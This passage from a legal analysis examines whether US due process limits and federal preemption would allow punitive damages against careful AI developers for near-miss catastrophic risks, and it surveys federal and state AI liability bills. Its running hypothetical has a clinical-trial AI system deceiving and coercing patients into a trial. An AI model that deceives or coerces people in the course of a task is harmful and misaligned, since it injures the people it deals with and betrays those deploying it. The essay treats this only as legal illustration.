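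The gunman has caused a near miss in Weil's sense. The shot was just as dangerous even though he was lucky, and paying $10 would not discourage him from firing again. But he was reckless, and Stevens imagined punitive damages of thousands of dollars rather than the expected cost of every death the bullet might have caused.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* is less favorable to the proposal. Jesse Williams, a lifelong Marlboro smoker, died of lung cancer, and an Oregon jury awarded his widow $79.5 million in punitive damages. In an opinion by Justice Breyer, a closely divided Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The Court reasoned that the company cannot defend itself against absent victims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the danger, and that the jury would have to guess how many victims there were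 and how badly they were hurt.

Breyer did allow jurors to consider other people when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Conduct that "risks harm to many", he wrote, is likely worse than conduct that endangers a few. Krauss takes this to mean that jurors may think about strangers when deciding whether to punish but must forget them when setting the amount, and he doubts that anyone can do that. The distinction is a little less strange than he suggests, because a more reprehensible act can justify a larger award, so danger to strangers can still affect the amount. But the jury cannot include the strangers' losses in the award.

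Weil's formula does almost exactly that, because it starts from the expected cost of a million deaths. His defenders could argue that the developer would be paying for a risk it took, not for harm to anyone outside the suit, since the catastrophe did not happen. The developer can also contest the estimate through its own experts, which partly answers Breyer's worry about absent victims. But it would be odd if a state could make a company pay for the possible deaths of people outside the suit when it could not do so for actual deaths. Breyer's concern about guesswork is also stronger here, since nobody can count the victims of a disaster that did not happen.

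*TXO* is closer on the facts, but *Philip Morris* would probably control the calculation. In *Gore* and *State Farm*, the Court described potential harm as harm to the plaintiff, and in *TXO* the main potential victim was the company that won the award. If the 1 in 10,000 risk of a million deaths fell equally on about 340 million Americans, one patient's share of the expected loss would be about $3, at $10 million per life. A one in a million chance of human extinction would add $10. These sums would justify almost no punitive damages.

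A patient could ask the court to count her possible death without discounting it for probability. With 100 patients, the potential harm would be $1 billion, and the punitive award would be only ten times that. But TXO's scheme would have done its damage if it had worked as planned, whereas the AI catastrophe was very unlikely. A court that ignored that difference could justify enormous awards for almost any accident, because most accidents could conceivably have killed someone.

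Justice Stevens dissented in *Philip Morris* and saw no reason why punitive damages should not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. If his view had won, Weil's proposal would face a much smaller obstacle.

### The $10 billion award

Some of the reprehensibility factors favor the patients. They suffered physical illness, which the Court treats more seriously than financial loss, and the developer exposed many other people to danger. The system also deceived them. But the Court's list of aggravating factors concerns malice or deceit by the defendant, and a company that tried to build an honest system did not itself lie to anyone. If it also took every known precaution, it did not recklessly disregard safety, so its conduct would rank near the bottom of the reprehensibility scale.

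A ratio of 200 to 1 is far outside the range the Court has approved when compensatory damages are substantial. If a judge reduced the punitive award to nine times the compensatory damages, the patients would receive $450 million from it. The near miss had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, so before release the developer would expect to pay $45 million for a $1 billion risk. If the judge allowed only an award equal to the compensatory damages, the developer would expect to pay $5 million.

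The formula shows why this would happen so often. When the two elasticities are equal, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is N ÷ CT, the expected uninsurable harm divided by the expected compensable harm. In the illustration, that is $1 billion divided by $5 million. The ratio would stay in single digits only if the developer could expect to cause at least $111 million in ordinary, compensable injuries. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might cause that much. If the expected total were $200 million, the ratio would be 5 to 1, and the award would have a reasonable chance of surviving this guidepost.

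The due process limits therefore weaken Weil's scheme most where a system rarely hurts anyone but might cause a disaster. Adding a one in a million chance of extinction raises the uninsurable harm to $81 billion, and the ratio would then fall to nine only if the developer expected about $9 billion in ordinary injuries.

Under the third guidepost, a judge has little to compare with the award if the state has no penalty for creating an uninsurable risk. Alabama's courts look at earlier awards instead, and a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the sum they upheld against Springhill Memorial Hospital. A legislature could help by enacting a large civil penalty for the same conduct, but this may not help much, because the Alabama Supreme Court cites legal scholars who consider this guidepost the least useful of the three.

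Some states would also cut the award based on what the defendant can pay. Alabama's judges say that punitive damages should sting a defendant without destroying it. A developer that could raise only $200 billion would ask for a reduction on this ground if a jury included extinction in its calculation and awarded $810 billion.

### Would a statute give fair notice?

The Court in *Gore* required fair notice of both the conduct a state may punish and how severe the punishment may be. A state court that adopted Weil's rule in the first near miss case would give the developer neither kind of notice. There is some precedent for allowing this. Krauss observes that in *TXO* the Court upheld liability for slander of title, a tort that West Virginia had not previously recognised. But the Court decided *TXO* three years before *Gore*, and the company had acted in bad faith.

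Weil thinks a statute would improve the odds. He is clearly right about the first kind of notice. If an act makes developers owe punitive damages after a near miss even if they were careful, and it takes effect before they train or release a system, they cannot claim the rule surprised them.

Notice of the amount requires more detail. If the act only told juries to charge for uninsurable risk, a developer could not predict from its text what it might owe. In the earlier illustration, the award ranged from $10 billion to $810 billion depending on which expert the jury believed about extinction. If the state instead published an estimate of the risk, a value for each life and the formula, the developer could calculate the amount before release. A reviewing judge would also have a formula to apply, which Alabama's judges lack in death cases.

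Alabama's own courts require less warning. In the Springhill case, the judges compared the $10 million award with one they had upheld in 2021, seven years after the patient died, so nobody could have known about that award when the hospital treated him. The US Supreme Court might require more, since it thought a $2,000 fine had left BMW without warning of a $2 million award.

Weil's economic argument and the Court's due process rules also treat errors differently. Weil told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not systematically biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But a judge applying *Gore* reviews one award at a time, so a low award against one developer does not offset an excessive award against another.

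Trout cites Weil's own article when he warns that the proposal may violate due process, so the two agree that the risk exists but disagree about whether it is worth taking. The government fee that Trout prefers would avoid the due process guideposts, because there would be no injured plaintiff and no punitive award to compare with her loss.

Even perfect notice would not make every award constitutional. The Court has said that a grossly excessive punishment serves no legitimate purpose and takes property arbitrarily. A $1 million parking fine, for example, would be unconstitutional even if the sign stated the amount. A statute would do more for Weil's proposal than give notice, because it could explain that the damages are meant to match a risk and show how they do so, but the ratio would still be 200 to 1.

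### Civil penalties and statutory damages

A state might do better to set statutory damages, which are amounts a legislature fixes in advance for a particular wrong, so the plaintiff need not prove an equal loss. The Court has judged these more leniently than punitive damages. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, and an Arkansas statute allowed a penalty of between $50 and $300. The Court upheld an award of $75, about 114 times the loss. It said a statutory penalty fails only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable", and that the legislature could fit the amount to the public wrong rather than to the passenger's private injury.

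That last point is close to what Weil needs, because the public risk from a near miss is far greater than the patients' loss. A state might set a schedule of payments that rise with a system's officially assessed risk, and give the money to the people injured in the near miss. Such payments would have a much better chance of surviving a due process challenge than a $10 billion jury award.

But $75 is far less than $10 billion. In 2022 a federal appeals court considered about $925 million in statutory damages against ViSalus, which had made roughly 1.85 million unlawful automated calls. The damages were only $500 per call, the statutory minimum, but the court held that the total might be unconstitutional and told the trial judge to reconsider it under the 1919 test.

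Renaming the damages would achieve little if the jury still estimated the risk and chose the amount, because a judge could reasonably treat the result as punitive damages and apply *Gore*. Krauss cites a 1994 case in which the Supreme Court held that a union was entitled to a criminal jury trial over contempt fines, even though they had been labeled "civil." He thinks governments use punitive damages and civil penalties to carry out public policy without giving defendants the protections of criminal law. In his view, the more openly Weil's damages serve the public, the less they belong in a private lawsuit.

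Who receives the money also matters. Krauss would prefer to limit punitive damages through the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Court rejected that approach in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), but the government had no share of the award in that case. In *Philip Morris*, Oregon was due to take 60 percent, and Stevens thought this strengthened the comparison with a fine. If a state sent 75 percent of the clinical trial award to an AI safety fund, the developer could make the same argument. A penalty paid entirely to the state would plainly be a fine, and a judge would ask whether it was grossly disproportionate to the offence. The penalty would be harder to justify under that test if the defendant had been careful.

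### People and conduct in other states

Dr Gore's jury calculated $4 million by multiplying his $4,000 loss by the number of similar cars BMW had sold across the country, including some sold in states where the sales were legal. Alabama's high court rejected the multiplication, and the US Supreme Court agreed that a state may protect its own consumers but may not punish a company in order to change what it lawfully does elsewhere. Still, BMW began disclosing every repair nationwide as soon as the jury returned its verdict, according to the text of the opinion from Duke Law.

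In *State Farm* the Court added that lawful conduct in other states may help to show that a defendant acted deliberately, if it is connected to the plaintiff's injury. But the jury cannot punish the defendant for that conduct. A patient could therefore use the developer's test results from another state to show what the developer knew, but she could not seek punitive damages for its release of the same system there.

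Weil's formula creates a harder problem, since most of the million potential victims would live outside any one state. The patients could argue that, unlike Gore, they are not asking the jury to punish separate conduct elsewhere, because the developer made a single decision that endangered people everywhere. The developer would reply that a state has no right to collect damages for the lives of people in the other 49.

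If the developer won that argument, a state with 2 percent of the potential victims could impose punitive damages for only that share of the risk. Under the formula, the award would fall from $10 billion to $200 million. That is four times the compensatory damages, so it might satisfy the second guidepost. But the developer would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety unless near misses in other states led to similar awards.

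The state where the developer trains its systems has a better claim to impose punitive damages for the whole risk. California, for example, could argue that it was regulating a company's conduct within the state, regardless of who might have died as a result. *Philip Morris* would still be an obstacle if the jury added up the losses of people outside the suit.

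## Could federal law override a state's choice?

Federal law could preempt, or override, a state's rule on punitive damages even if the rule satisfied every due process limit, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state statutes and common law. Congress had not enacted any of the leading AI safety bills by late November 2026, as Tam noted in *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules. But several of those bills would stop states from passing some kinds of AI law, and a few words in each would determine whether a state could still impose punitive damages on a careful developer.

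### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. Courts can also find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, when the state law would obstruct the purpose of the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room to add their own rules.

A developer could seldom claim that it was impossible to obey both federal and state law, since it could follow every federal rule and still pay a state punitive award. It would instead argue that the award obstructed the purposes of federal law. Suppose a federal agency approved the clinical trial system after weighing its benefits against its dangers, and a state jury then ordered the developer to pay $10 billion in punitive damages for the same dangers. The developer would argue that the jury had in effect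 overruled the agency.

Congress can reduce this risk with a savings clause that preserves some or all state law, but the protection is not complete. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued under local tort law. The federal car safety statute had a clause preserving common law liability. The Supreme Court still barred her claim, by five votes to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice.

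### A propeller, a cigarette and a catheter

The wording of a federal statute can block a state legislature but leave the state's courts free to act. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for selling it without a propeller guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different safety standard for boat equipment. A unanimous Supreme Court held that those words covered the enactments of legislatures and agencies but not common law claims, which the act's savings clause also preserved. The Coast Guard's decision not to require guards, after considering them, did not prevent a jury from finding the engine unsafe.

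Stevens thought Congress could sensibly treat common law claims differently because they compensate people who have been hurt. That reason fits compensatory damages better than punitive ones, so a developer might use it to argue that a similar clause preserves only the compensatory part of an award.

Ten years earlier, in *Cipollone v. Liggett*, the Court had considered two versions of a federal cigarette law. The 1965 version barred states from requiring any "statement" about smoking and health in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes, but it did not block damages claims. In 1969 Congress replaced that language and barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in cigarette advertising. Stevens, writing for four justices on this point, held that the new words also covered common law duties, because having to pay damages can govern a company's conduct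 as effectively as a statute. The smoker's family could no longer argue that later advertisements should have carried clearer warnings, but claims for fraud and breach of an express promise survived.

The Court gave "requirement" the same broad meaning in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), after a catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale, and the federal statute barred states from adding to or departing from federal requirements. Justice Scalia's opinion in the 8–1 decision held that a jury could not impose a stricter standard through the common law. He worried that jurors see the patient a design has injured but not the patients it has helped. An AI developer could make the same complaint about a jury that had met the victims of a near miss.

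### Plutonium in Oklahoma

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because damages from the worst accident could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. In November 1974, plutonium contaminated the body and apartment of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. She died in a car crash shortly afterwards, and her father sued over the contamination. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages.

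Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety and that the punitive award amounted to state regulation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice White found that Congress had reserved safety regulation for federal officials but had also assumed that injured people would keep their state tort remedies, and that Congress had accepted any tension between the two. The Court did not decide whether the $10 million award was excessive, and the parties later settled for $1.38 million.

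Justice Blackmun, in dissent, would have allowed compensatory damages but not punitive ones, because punitive damages exist to change how a company behaves. His objection applies even more strongly to Weil's proposal, which openly aims to change how much risk developers take. But the objection did not win a majority, even though federal control of safety in that field was close to total, so a state has a good argument that federal AI safety rules would not by themselves preempt punitive damages.

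Congress can override a state's choice by statute, and in 1988 it did so for much of the nuclear industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government had long agreed to indemnify nuclear companies, meaning that it would pay certain claims on their behalf. The 1988 amendments forbid courts to award punitive damages over a nuclear incident against anyone for whom the United States must make payments under such an agreement. The bar applies whether the state's rule comes from a statute or a judge. Without it, taxpayers could end up paying a company's punitive damages. Congress would have the same reason to bar punitive damages if it adopted a federal insurance scheme for AI like the one Trout proposed in 2024.

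### What the federal AI proposals would reach

The table applies the main federal measures to two possible state rules. One is a statute under which AI developers owe punitive damages after a near miss even if they were careful. The other is a decision by a state's highest court that drops the recklessness requirement for every abnormally dangerous activity with an uninsurable risk, whether or not it involves AI. The results are inferences from the measures' wording because no court has interpreted any of them.

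| Federal measure | AI punitive damages statute | General common law ruling | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025, failed) | Probably blocked | Probably preserved | Statute only |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Not blocked | Not blocked | Neither |
| Blackburn draft (March 2026) | Blocked only if it conflicts with certain provisions | Preserved | Possibly the statute |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Probably blocked for three years if it covers training | Probably preserved | Statute, in part |
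| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Probably not blocked | Probably not blocked | Neither |
| Proposals of November 2026 | Probably not blocked | Probably not blocked | Neither |

### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Weil had warned in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that the moratorium would replace emerging accountability with none. That was partly right. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), describes the moratorium as covering every state AI law that was not generally applicable, so it would have blocked a punitive damages statute written for AI developers but probably not ordinary negligence claims.

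Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" the same month (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme.

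The order does not displace state tort law. A president can direct federal officials, but the Constitution makes itself, treaties and federal laws supreme over state law, and Congress makes the federal laws. The task force must therefore persuade a judge that a state's rule violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. It could sue over a punitive damages statute, for example by arguing that it unduly burdens interstate trade. A common law ruling would be harder to attack because it comes from a private lawsuit, though the government could support the developer on appeal.

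Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made the same point about presidential power since the order appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also describes his group's objection to a Federal Trade Commission proposal. In July 2026 the commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. An agency's regulations can preempt state law if Congress gave it the power to issue them, but a policy statement only expresses the agency's view, which judges don't have to accept.

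Federal pressure can still influence state legislatures without legal force. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI transparency bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A legislature considering punitive damages against careful developers could expect a similar letter.

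### The Blackburn draft and the three-year freeze

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, has the wording most favorable to state courts. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) quotes its savings clause, which protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The clause expressly mentions the common law, as the one in *Geier* did, and a general ruling on punitive damages would fit that description well.

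A statute aimed at AI developers is not generally applicable, so it would lack that protection. But the draft has no blanket ban on state AI laws. Some of its provisions override state law only where the two conflict, and others expressly let states provide stronger protections. Because the draft would also create federal claims against developers, a company might argue that Congress had chosen the remedies and that a $10 billion state award interfered with that choice. *Geier* shows why the savings clause might not fully defeat that argument.

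The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, took a broader approach. For three years, it would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is uncertain how courts would read it. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. It exempts generally applicable laws and, less clearly, "post-deployment activities".

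That wording would probably cover a statute that made developers liable for training a dangerous system. A statute that applied only after a released system had hurt someone would have a better chance of surviving, but the developer would point out that the jury was really judging its decision to release the system. A general common law ruling should survive. A ruling that only AI training is abnormally dangerous would be at greater risk of preemption, since a developer could say the court had singled out AI development.

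In a letter that Broadband Breakfast quotes, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The provision's vague wording supports their warning. The freeze lasts only three years, but a developer could delay a punitive award for years by arguing preemption, even if the states won every case.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets frontier safety statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois.

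The ban applies to any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". After *Cipollone* and *Riegel*, a court could easily read "requirement" to include common law duties, so a judge-made rule would be no safer than a statute. Both state rules in the table should survive because they cover a different subject from the ban. Punitive damages make a developer pay for an injury and a risk, but do not require it to disclose, audit or report anything.

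The bill would do more damage to the other measures that a punitive damages statute needs. A state could not require developers to report near misses, so companies would find it easier to settle them quietly. It also could not make developers open their models to outside testers, whose results would supply the probabilities in Weil's formula. The bill might also block compulsory insurance. It bans any requirement to obtain "approval" from an outside body as a condition of training a model, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that an insurer's inspection amounts to such approval.

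Federal duties would fill some of these gaps. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and publish risk assessments, which a plaintiff could quote. She could also demand internal test results through ordinary court procedure, which does not target AI developers. But the bill exempts the most detailed assessments from freedom of information requests.

Licensed private verifiers would make those assessments. If a catastrophic risk that a verifier had assessed came about, the bill would bar all state-law claims against the verifier. The only claim left would be a federal one for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The clause also helps plaintiffs who sue developers, because a judge could reasonably infer that Congress meant to give developers no immunity when it wrote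 an explicit one for verifiers in the same act.

A developer would still have an implied preemption argument. The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds that they do, the developer could argue that a state may not charge it $1 billion for a risk that the federal scheme accepts. *Silkwood* is a good reply, because Kerr-McGee also operated under federal safety rules. The state could also reply that charging a developer for a risk does not prohibit the developer from taking it.

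### October to December 2026

Congress enacted nothing on the subject in these months, but the proposals became more favourable to state law. On 19 November Trahan's office released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with what it calls floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

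The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has privately circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws in roughly the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, so liability appears to fall outside the draft's override.

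A federal floor that permitted stricter state laws would work well for a state that only dropped the recklessness requirement. It would be harder to apply to the compromise a legislature might actually pass, which would lower the threshold but add a cap on the award. Careful developers would owe more than before and reckless ones might owe less, so a court would struggle to decide whether the state law was stricter. The question would arise only if the final federal text covered liability.

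Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes a sweeping ban on state laws less likely. But Trump can veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a national standard mostly complain about conflicting duties. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gives the example of some state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He thinks such burdens fall hardest on small firms. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but almost all of that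 is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use, and the estimate has little bearing on tort law.

Weil replies that liability does not create this kind of patchwork. Under strict liability, a developer does not have to follow a different checklist in each state. It has the same reason everywhere to make its system safe, and it must pay damages if it fails to do so. He is right that damages awards in different states rarely conflict, but his argument is weaker for punitive damages than for compensation because some states cap punitive awards tightly and others do not cap them at all.

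A better argument for a national rule is that states might charge for the same risk twice. Suppose California charged a developer for the whole of a $1 billion risk because the training took place there, and the other 49 states, with about 88 percent of the population, each charged for the danger to their own residents. The developer would expect to pay about $1.88 billion for a $1 billion risk. If only one small state acted, the developer would expect to pay far too little. Congress could set a single charge, and it would not face the rule that stops one state from punishing conduct in another. Weil himself sees an argument for federal liability rules, partly because Congress could coordinate them with insurance and safety testing.

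Expertise is another reason to favour federal control. Bullock argues that no state can match the federal government's capacity to write and enforce technical rules, and that the federal government should start building that capacity now. Even some defenders of state power would leave the largest risks to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, wants states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

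That division makes sense for safety rules but less sense for lawsuits. A near miss injures particular people in a particular state, and that state's courts would hear their claims anyway. The catastrophic risk matters only when the jury sets the punitive damages. Weil also doubts that Congress would act, given its record on technology. If Congress blocked state liability first and then failed to agree on a federal rule, developers would owe nothing for uninsurable risks.

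Bullock would accept federal preemption if each state rule were replaced by a federal rule that serves the same purpose. By that test, Congress does not yet have a good reason to preempt state punitive damages for AI. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers who break its rules, but a developer that complied and still created a $1 billion risk would pay nothing for that risk. When Congress barred punitive damages for indemnified nuclear accidents, it at least kept a system for compensating victims.

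## Which bills have been proposed, and what do they do about punitive damages?

Congress has so far left states free to decide whether a careful AI developer can owe punitive damages. State legislators have mostly worked on compensatory damages. Several of their bills would make developers strictly liable, while an Illinois bill would protect developers from most claims after a disaster. None of California's SB 1047, Rhode Island's two House bills, Maryland's HB 712, Illinois's SB 3444 and a model bill called the ARCH Act would change the culpability threshold for punitive damages. Some other bill could change it, since legislators in all 50 states introduced AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

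| Bill | Status | Who would be liable | Fault required of the developer | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Developers of very large models, in suits by the attorney general | Breach of the bill's duties, chiefly reasonable care | Only for oppression, fraud or malice |
| Rhode Island H 5224 and S 358 | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | Developers of very large models, to non-users | None, but the system must have misbehaved | No clause in H 5224 |
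| Rhode Island H 8052 | Introduced February 2026 | Developers of any AI system | None, but the system must have misbehaved | No clause |
| New York A8833 | In committee, January 2026 | Developers of very large models, to non-users | None, but the system must have misbehaved | Existing law probably applies |
| Maryland HB 712 | Introduced February 2026 | Developers, and sometimes the companies using the system | Lack of reasonable care | No clause |
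| New Jersey A5607 | In committee, October 2026 | Chatbot providers, to users | None | Existing law probably applies |
| ARCH Act | Model bill, July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, after a catastrophe | None | No clause, but adds civil penalties |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in committee, May 2026 | Developers who fall outside the bill's shield | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published safety documents | No clause |

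### The vetoed California bill

California's *SB 1047* would have let the state's attorney general seek punitive damages under Civil Code section 3294(a). The attorney general would have had to prove oppression, fraud or malice, as any plaintiff seeking punitive damages under that section must today. A developer that had merely been careless would not have owed punitive damages. The bill also would not have changed victims' own claims. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

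The bill's civil penalties came closer to Weil's idea. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation injured someone or created "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", so the state could have penalised a developer for some near misses.

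In the earlier illustration, the developer could probably refuse a $900 million delay without being reckless, but the attorney general could have argued that the remaining $1 billion risk was unreasonable. The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power had cost $500 million, the developer would have paid at most $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. The cap rose to 30 percent, or $150 million, for a later violation. A developer that had met all the bill's duties would have paid no penalty, however large the remaining risk.

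SB 1047 would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included near misses, such as a system acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A punitive damages statute would need a similar reporting duty.

### Comparing the system with a person

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), or H 5224, would make an AI developer owe compensation, however careful it had been, if its system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it. The bill used SB 1047's size threshold and protected only people who were not using the system. It did not apply if a user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the behaviour or could reasonably have anticipated it.

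The clinical trial system would qualify, because a human recruiter who deceived and coerced patients would commit a tort and perhaps a crime. If the firm running the trial had no reason to expect this, the developer would owe the patients compensation even without proof of negligence. The hospital robot that dropped a tray because of its weak gripper would probably not qualify, because H 5224 gave developers a defence for a "capabilities failure", in which the system does its job badly but not in a way that would be wrongful for a person. This distinction resembles Weil's use of elasticity to single out injuries closely connected to catastrophic risk. Developers also had a defence if the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

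Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored its Senate companion, S 358. Gu said the legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms" in a statement that What's Up Newp published. In February 2026 Carson introduced another bill that would add a section with the same number to the state's laws, which suggests that neither earlier bill passed.

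That bill, H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), is broader in some respects. It covers AI systems of any size and does not exclude injuries to users. The developer can no longer avoid strict liability by showing that a user should have anticipated the behaviour. It avoids that liability only if the user, or a company that modified the system, intended the behaviour or caused it through negligence.

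But H 8052 also broadens developers' two defences. In H 5224 they applied only to strict liability, whereas in H 8052 each is "an absolute defense to liability", including liability under the common law. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug dose that any careful doctor would also recommend, but the developer knows from unpublished tests that the dose is dangerous. Under current law, a patient could sue the developer for concealing the tests and ask for punitive damages. Under H 8052, the developer could argue that it owed nothing because its system had met the standard of care for doctors.

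H 8052's sponsors meant it to expand liability, but it could in this way protect a reckless developer. They may not have intended this, and the drafting is careless elsewhere too. The defences apply to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines.

New York's bill closely follows Rhode Island's 2025 bill. The machine-written summary in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes the same size threshold, comparison with a human and defences. The bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Weil has worked with lawmakers in both states on AI liability bills. But neither Rhode Island House bill contains his proposal on punitive damages.

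### Could a presumed state of mind support punitive damages?

Fraud and battery require intent, so both Rhode Island House bills include a rule about the AI system's state of mind. The jury considers whether a person who acted as the system did would have had the necessary mental state. If that is more likely than not, the court presumes that the system had it too, and the developer must persuade the jury otherwise. The developer cannot argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

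A person who lied to patients to get them into a drug trial would have meant to deceive them, so a jury could presume the same intent in the clinical trial system. The patients might then argue that deliberate deceit justifies punitive damages under existing law, no matter how careful the developer had been.

That argument would probably fail under H 8052. The presumption applies only to a mental state relevant to "the elements of the tort". Intent to deceive is an element of fraud, but courts usually treat the aggravated conduct that justifies punitive damages as a separate question. The developer would argue that the presumption helps the patients prove fraud but doesn't help them get punitive damages.

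The presumption also applies to the system's mental state, not the company's. The closest comparison is an employee who defrauds a customer. Under the rule that the California court applied to Ford, an employer owes punitive damages only if it or one of its managers took part in the wrong, authorised it or later approved it. A careful developer would have done none of these. The patients would have a better argument in a state where employers owe punitive damages for any malicious act an employee commits on the job, but they would still have to persuade a judge to treat software as an employee.

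Even then, the presumption might not meet the standard of proof for punitive damages. It arises once the jury finds it more likely than not that the comparison with a person holds, but most states require clear and convincing evidence.

If a court accepted the argument despite these problems, a developer could owe punitive damages without malice or recklessness of its own. But the jury would be punishing the system's lies to the patients, so the award would not have to reflect the $1 billion risk to everyone else. The same reasoning would apply to a shopping chatbot that lied about a sofa, even though that lie creates no risk of catastrophe. A legislature that wanted Weil's result would do better to write it into the bill.

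### Product liability in Maryland and New Jersey

The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), or HB 712, treats certain AI systems as products but makes developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A plaintiff who claims the design was defective must also prove that the developer knew or should have known of the defect, and that a practical alternative design would have avoided or reduced the danger. If Weil is right that even the leading companies do not know how to build safe systems, the plaintiff may be unable to identify a safer design.

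The bill would also create a rebuttable presumption that a system is not defective if the developer tested it in line with industry best practice, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed them. But the bill's definition of a design helps plaintiffs because it includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer could not avoid a claim simply by saying that nobody had programmed its system to deceive patients.

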